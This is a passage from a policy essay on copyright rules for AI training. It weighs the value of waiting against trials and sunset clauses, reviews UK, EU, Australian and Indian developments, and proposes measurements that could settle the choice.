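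This objection also applies to the present law, because if economists can't measure what longer terms produce, they can't show that the existing term is right. The objection is strongest against reforms that are hard to reverse.

The payoffs also change while lawmakers are deciding. Suppose the country in the example spends 20 to reach D, but new technology has meanwhile cut D's value from 85 to 60. The country ends up with 40, compared with 59 if it had moved to B. This could easily have happened to a country that adopted an excellent training licence in 2023. By 2026 many publishers were more worried about Google's AI Overviews, which a rule on training would hardly affect.

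An arrangement far from the current one can also be a bad choice now and a good one later. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of the Apple Macintosh, which needed about fifteen times as much computing power to update its graphical screen as its rival, DOS, needed to update plain text. Most buyers reasonably chose DOS while computing was expensive, and moved to graphical screens when it became cheap. Similarly, bulk licensing of ordinary web pages may be a bad choice now but could become practical if pages carried reliable, machine-readable information about their owners.

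Existing rules may also reflect lessons that their critics don't know. ICLE warns that people who focus on one defect in a law tend to assume that removing it must be good, and overlook what else the fix would change. Liebowitz gave critics of long copyright terms a similar warning with his point about marketing. The EU database right became fairly harmless only after judges worked out its limits in actual disputes, and a replacement would have to go through the same process.

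How much respect an old rule deserves depends on how it arose. The rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas has been useful in disputes over books, films and software, and judges have had many chances to find fault with it. By contrast, Congress added twenty years to copyright terms in 1998 after owners whose copyrights would soon expire asked for the extension. The Supreme Court upheld it by deferring to Congress, without deciding whether it was good policy.

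## Changing the law when its effects are uncertain

A government can't know in advance how a copyright rule for AI will turn out, so it has to choose when to act as well as what to do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are obvious, people have organised their work and spending around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, an Edwardian royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. If its members had foreseen smog and traffic jams, they could have acted while Britain had few cars.

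Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct easily, rather than wait until they are sure. Economists quantify this preference as option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 using the example of a government deciding whether to build on wild land. The government can build later but can't restore the wilderness, so it should sometimes leave the land alone even when the expected benefits of building exceed the costs.

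### What waiting is worth

Suppose a country is considering a copyright exception that would let developers train AI on any work without permission, and that it could never withdraw. In this invented example, the exception has a 60 per cent chance of producing a net social benefit of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of producing a net harm of 100. The country could adopt the exception now. It could wait until it knows the effects, which would reduce the benefit by 20 in the good case because people would get better tools later. Or it might find a way to run the exception as a trial and end it at a loss of 20 if it does harm.

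| | Exception does good (60%) | Exception does harm (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, permanently | +100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide | +80 | 0 | 48 |
| Run a trial | +100 | −20 | 52 |

Adopting a permanent exception now has an expected value of 20, but waiting is worth 28 more, because it avoids an average loss of 40 from the harmful case and gives up an average benefit of only 12 through delay. The country should adopt the exception immediately only if it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the exception would do good.

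Waiting would be worth slightly less than adopting now if delay reduced the payoff in the good case by 67 instead of 20. That might happen if developers in other countries gained a lead that nobody could later close.

Waiting is also worse than adopting the exception now if the country learns nothing in the meantime. If only a trial can show what the exception does, a country that waits makes the same gamble later. If the delay cuts both the gain and the harm by a fifth, the gamble is then worth 16 instead of 20. With the same loss from delay, waiting for imperfect evidence is still better than adopting now if that evidence points the right way more than 65 per cent of the time.

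The trial does best here partly because the example's assumptions favor it. Developers may invest less under a rule that could end. If that cut the gain in the good case from 100 to below about 93, waiting would be better. Waiting would also be better if ending the trial caused a loss of more than 30, so the choice depends heavily on how much damage a government could undo.

### What a government could take back

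A parliament can repeal a copyright exception in a few months, although shareholders who expected it to last will resist. A new right for copyright owners is harder to remove because treaties set minimum protections and many constitutions protect property. Australia's federal parliament, for example, may acquire property only "on just terms".

Repealing a right to train on copyrighted works doesn't remove those works from models that developers have already trained. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done to several firms that trained on personal data without proper consent. But if a developer has published the weights, nobody can collect all the copies, and developers may have trained newer models on the old one's output. Models date quickly, though, so a company that lost the right to train on new works would soon have an ageing product.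 Restrictions on training are easier to reverse. The experiments that restored missing subjects to small models suggest that a developer could add the withheld works later and recover most of the lost quality.

Ending a copyright exception wouldn't bring back illustrators who had retrained for other work. New people can replace them, but a literary translator needs many more years of practice than a stock photographer. Much of this loss would happen under a strict rule too, so careers would still end while a government waited for evidence.

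Licensing markets can disappear too. In a joint letter of October 2026, the News Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders' groups told the Australian prime minister that proposals to let developers train on copyrighted work by default would "destroy fast-developing voluntary AI licensing markets". These groups have an interest in saying so, but few developers would keep paying for material they could use for free. Delay can also slow the growth of these markets. The UK government acknowledges that unresolved lawsuits discourage investment in licensing systems, because a ruling could make those systems obsolete.

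A broad exception is usually harder to take back than a requirement to get permission, though the requirement can also have lasting effects, especially when a developer builds its data centres in another country.

### Britain's decision to wait

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the UK government to assess the economic effects of four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences for all training and applying that rule to imported models, creating a broad exception with an opt-out, or creating one without. Officials described each option's probable effects on copyright owners, developers and users, and compared them with two possible futures. In one, developers keep training in permissive countries and pay for little of what British owners have put online. In the other, foreign court rulings or better tools for blocking crawlers lead developers to buy many more licences.

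The government did not estimate the monetary value of the options or choose a preferred one, because the evidence was changing too fast. It promised a full assessment if it proposed legislation. In its March 2026 report, it also ruled out the broad exception and dropped its earlier preference for the opt-out version.

Comparing the options under two possible futures was a sensible response to uncertainty. A strict British rule would bring copyright owners a lot of new income in the first future but much less in the second, when developers would already be paying. Which future arrives depends largely on American courts. Britain can't influence them, so it has a specific reason to wait for their rulings. Still, officials could have found out which uncertainties matter to the choice by calculating how large each effect would need to be for one option to overtake another, even without knowing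 its actual size.

In *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons says there have been five years of consultation and argues that more uncertainty could discourage developers from focusing on Britain. It also says that copyright owners still can't easily find out whose works a developer has used. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who follows digital regulation, called waiting the perspective of "the spectator, not the player". The government's own assessment of December 2024 supports the critics, because it found that the existing law failed to give owners control, developers access, or anyone enough transparency.

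The government defended its caution in August 2026, in its response to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a law making developers disclose the works they train on. It said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and supported the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. This condition is close to the Pareto test, which almost no copyright reform could pass. Demanding confidence also rules out useful experiments, such as the trial in the example, which is the best choice although it has a 40 per cent chance of doing harm.

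The delay probably does little harm to British users, since they can use models trained abroad. It does more harm to local developers, and creators go on losing work while they wait for a decision. How much the government learns during the delay is therefore important. It has commissioned research on how creative businesses license works and use AI, and plans further surveys of AI firms and adoption. As the government describes them, none of these studies would test whether payment leads creators to make more works, or how much worse a leading model would perform without the works whose owners object.

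Some of the promised work may also be late. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee for culture and media, sent the minister for creative industries the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026). She asked which minister was now responsible after a reorganisation of departments, and when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their works online. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which the government had planned for the summer.

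### Europe, Australia and India

The European Parliament passed a resolution in March 2026 that called the current rules inadequate for generative AI. According to Oscar Guinea in Encompass, it asked for an additional licensing framework and stronger control for copyright owners. The resolution doesn't change the law, because only the European Commission can propose EU legislation. The Commission will have an occasion to respond when it reviews the 2019 copyright directive, which the directive requires it to do no sooner than June 2026. But it also has a reason to wait until the EU's highest court decides whether to follow Szpunar's opinion that the mining exception covers training.

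Guinea opposes compulsory licensing and notes that five large sectors, including finance, cars and pharmaceuticals, together produce more than nine times as much as the EU's creative industries. A 1 per cent fall in those sectors' output would therefore cancel out a 9 per cent rise in creative output. The arithmetic is right, but Guinea doesn't show that a licensing rule would reduce those sectors' output by 1 per cent, or even a tenth of that.

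Australia has changed direction more sharply. After refusing a data mining exception in October 2025, the government went further in July. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). In September an independent senator tabled confidential government documents with two proposals, which Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes:

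- A developer that has made deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that its owner hasn't protected.
- A developer would make deals with collecting societies, which could also license works by people in the same field who aren't members.

Under both proposals, creators who object would have to "digitally protect" their work. The opposition's legal spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called this an exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Under the deal quota, a developer could sign with the cheapest companies and then use everyone else's work without paying, whereas licences that cover non-members can bring those creators at least some payment. Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, mainly for broadcasting and photocopying, so Australia would have existing examples to draw on.

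The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a rights holders' group that opposes the proposals, said the government had released no draft law by 2 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reported that a former chair of Australia's competition regulator had urged ministers to reconsider the proposals and warned of a constitutional challenge.

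On 24 November, a parliamentary committee on AI published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported finding a new way to pay artists whose work trains AI. Both main parties backed this, but the music industry still opposed any change in the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, the music rights body APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

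Everyone in this dispute can endorse "control" because the word is so broad. An opt-out or a collective licence that creators can leave gives them some control, but less than a requirement to ask each of them first. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, wrote in December that neither the committee nor a class action that a large law firm was considering had yet answered the hard question. Australia has meanwhile had some of the disruption of a reform without the reform itself, because anyone thinking of building a licensing agency or a training centre there has seen the government's position shift within a year.

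India's proposed statutory licence would provide the most useful evidence, because governments have little experience of such a licence for AI training, but the proposal has stalled. The committee published its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. It had not prepared the second by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

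The Delhi High Court has also disagreed with the working paper, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The court held that developing language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. This is a strong objection to individual licences but a much weaker one to a single compulsory licence.

Britain said in March that it would watch India's approach before proposing changes. Watching is easier than experimenting, so each government has a reason to let another go first. If they all wait, nobody learns how creators respond to a statutory licence. This matches the case in the example where a trial is the only way to learn.

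### Rules that leave room to change

A legislature can give a new rule an expiry date, so that it ends unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Germany has done this twice with copyright exceptions. In 2003 it let teachers and researchers share parts of works online until the end of 2006. It then extended the exception three times and made it permanent in 2014. A wider set of exceptions, including one for non-commercial data mining, took effect in 2018 and was due to end in 2023, but legislators removed the expiry date in 2021. Expiry dates can therefore become a formality, at least for modest rules that few people want to end.

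US law forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years officials decide which uses to exempt. An exemption lapses unless they renew it, so its supporters have a reason to produce evidence. In 2012 officials declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones to change networks, and Congress restored it two years later. Since 2021 the exemptions have covered researchers who mine films and e-books for data. An expiry date on an AI exception would similarly make developers show what good it had done.

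The right length for a temporary exception depends on what lawmakers want to learn. Novelists may take three years to write a book, so a two-year exception would end before anyone could see whether they were writing less. The effect on uploads of stock pictures appears within months. A short term also discourages developers from investing, which is why waiting is better than a trial in the example.

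A review clause requires someone to study a rule, but the rule stays in force whatever the study finds. The EU's database directive required the Commission to report every three years, yet the database right is still in force after two evaluations found no proven benefit. A stronger clause would specify in advance which result ends the rule. For instance, a training exception could lapse if new uploads in the fields it covers fell by more than a tenth relative to similar fields.

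That kind of clause needs a comparison, so a trial limited to one sector should exclude part of that sector. Stock photography is a good candidate because agencies know who owns each picture and keep sales records. A government could randomly choose which subject categories the exception covers first. This would be similar to the marketplace that admitted AI images for some search terms and not others.

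Trials have weaknesses that careful design won't remove. A picture generator trained on works in the permitted categories will also compete with works in the others, so comparing the two groups will understate the harm. Photographers who expect the exception to end may also stay in business when a permanent one would have driven them out. Legislators must also decide whether developers may keep the models they trained during the trial, since ending the trial will help creators less if developers keep them, but fewer developers will take part if they must delete them.

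According to Simmons & Simmons, the British government is considering a narrower step, a copyright exception for scientific research, including commercial research, as long as the results don't compete with the original works. Such a rule would be easy to reverse because it would barely affect creators' sales, but for the same reason it would provide little evidence about the novels, songs and pictures at the centre of the dispute.

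Disclosure duties are useful whichever rule a country chooses, because every option except a plain exception depends on knowing which developers used which works. In a survey by a British collecting society for artists, 22 per cent of respondents said developers had used their work for training, and 63 per cent didn't know. The UK government thinks developers could publish general summaries of their training data but might find it unworkable to list every work. It also worries that very detailed duties could lead developers to withdraw products from the UK. A regulator could lower that risk by collecting the details in confidence and publishing only totals. It should ask for licence prices as well as lists of sources, since the terms of most deals are secret.

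### Measurements that would decide between the options

A study is worth waiting for only if its results could change the decision. Another survey showing that most creators want to be asked for permission wouldn't change it, because nobody disputes that they do. The measurements in the table could change the decision for anyone who judges copyright by its net social benefit.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What the result would favour |
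|---|---|---|
| How much a leading model loses without the works whose owners object | Train matched large models with and without them | A small loss favours requiring permission; a large one favours an exception or a statutory licence |
| How many more works creators make when developers pay for training | Pay a randomly chosen group and compare its output with that of others | No response favours free training; a strong one favours some form of payment |
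| How much of each fee goes on negotiation and administration | Require licensing organisations to publish accounts | Low costs favour a licensing market; high costs favour a statutory licence or an exception |
| How many sales a model trained only on licensed works would take from creators | Offer buyers a licensed generator and an ordinary one | If it takes nearly as many, no rule on training will protect creators' sales |
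| Why owners don't opt out | Ask a random sample of owners, and make opting out easy for half of them | If many more object once it is easy, low opt-out rates don't show consent |

The payment experiment is the most neglected of these. Most of the economic models assume that creators respond to pay, and the experiment would test whether they do when the pay is for AI training. Paying 5,000 illustrators £1,000 a year would cost £5 million a year before administrative costs, and a government could start without changing copyright law. The experiment would have to run for several years. Because £1,000 may be more than any realistic licence would pay, the organisers should offer different groups different sums.

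Training a leading model twice would cost far more, and only a few companies could do it. A government could ask for the result as a condition of a copyright exception, or use the largest public models instead. The result would also go out of date as developers changed their methods. The strength of writers' and illustrators' response to money probably changes more slowly, which is another reason to measure it early.
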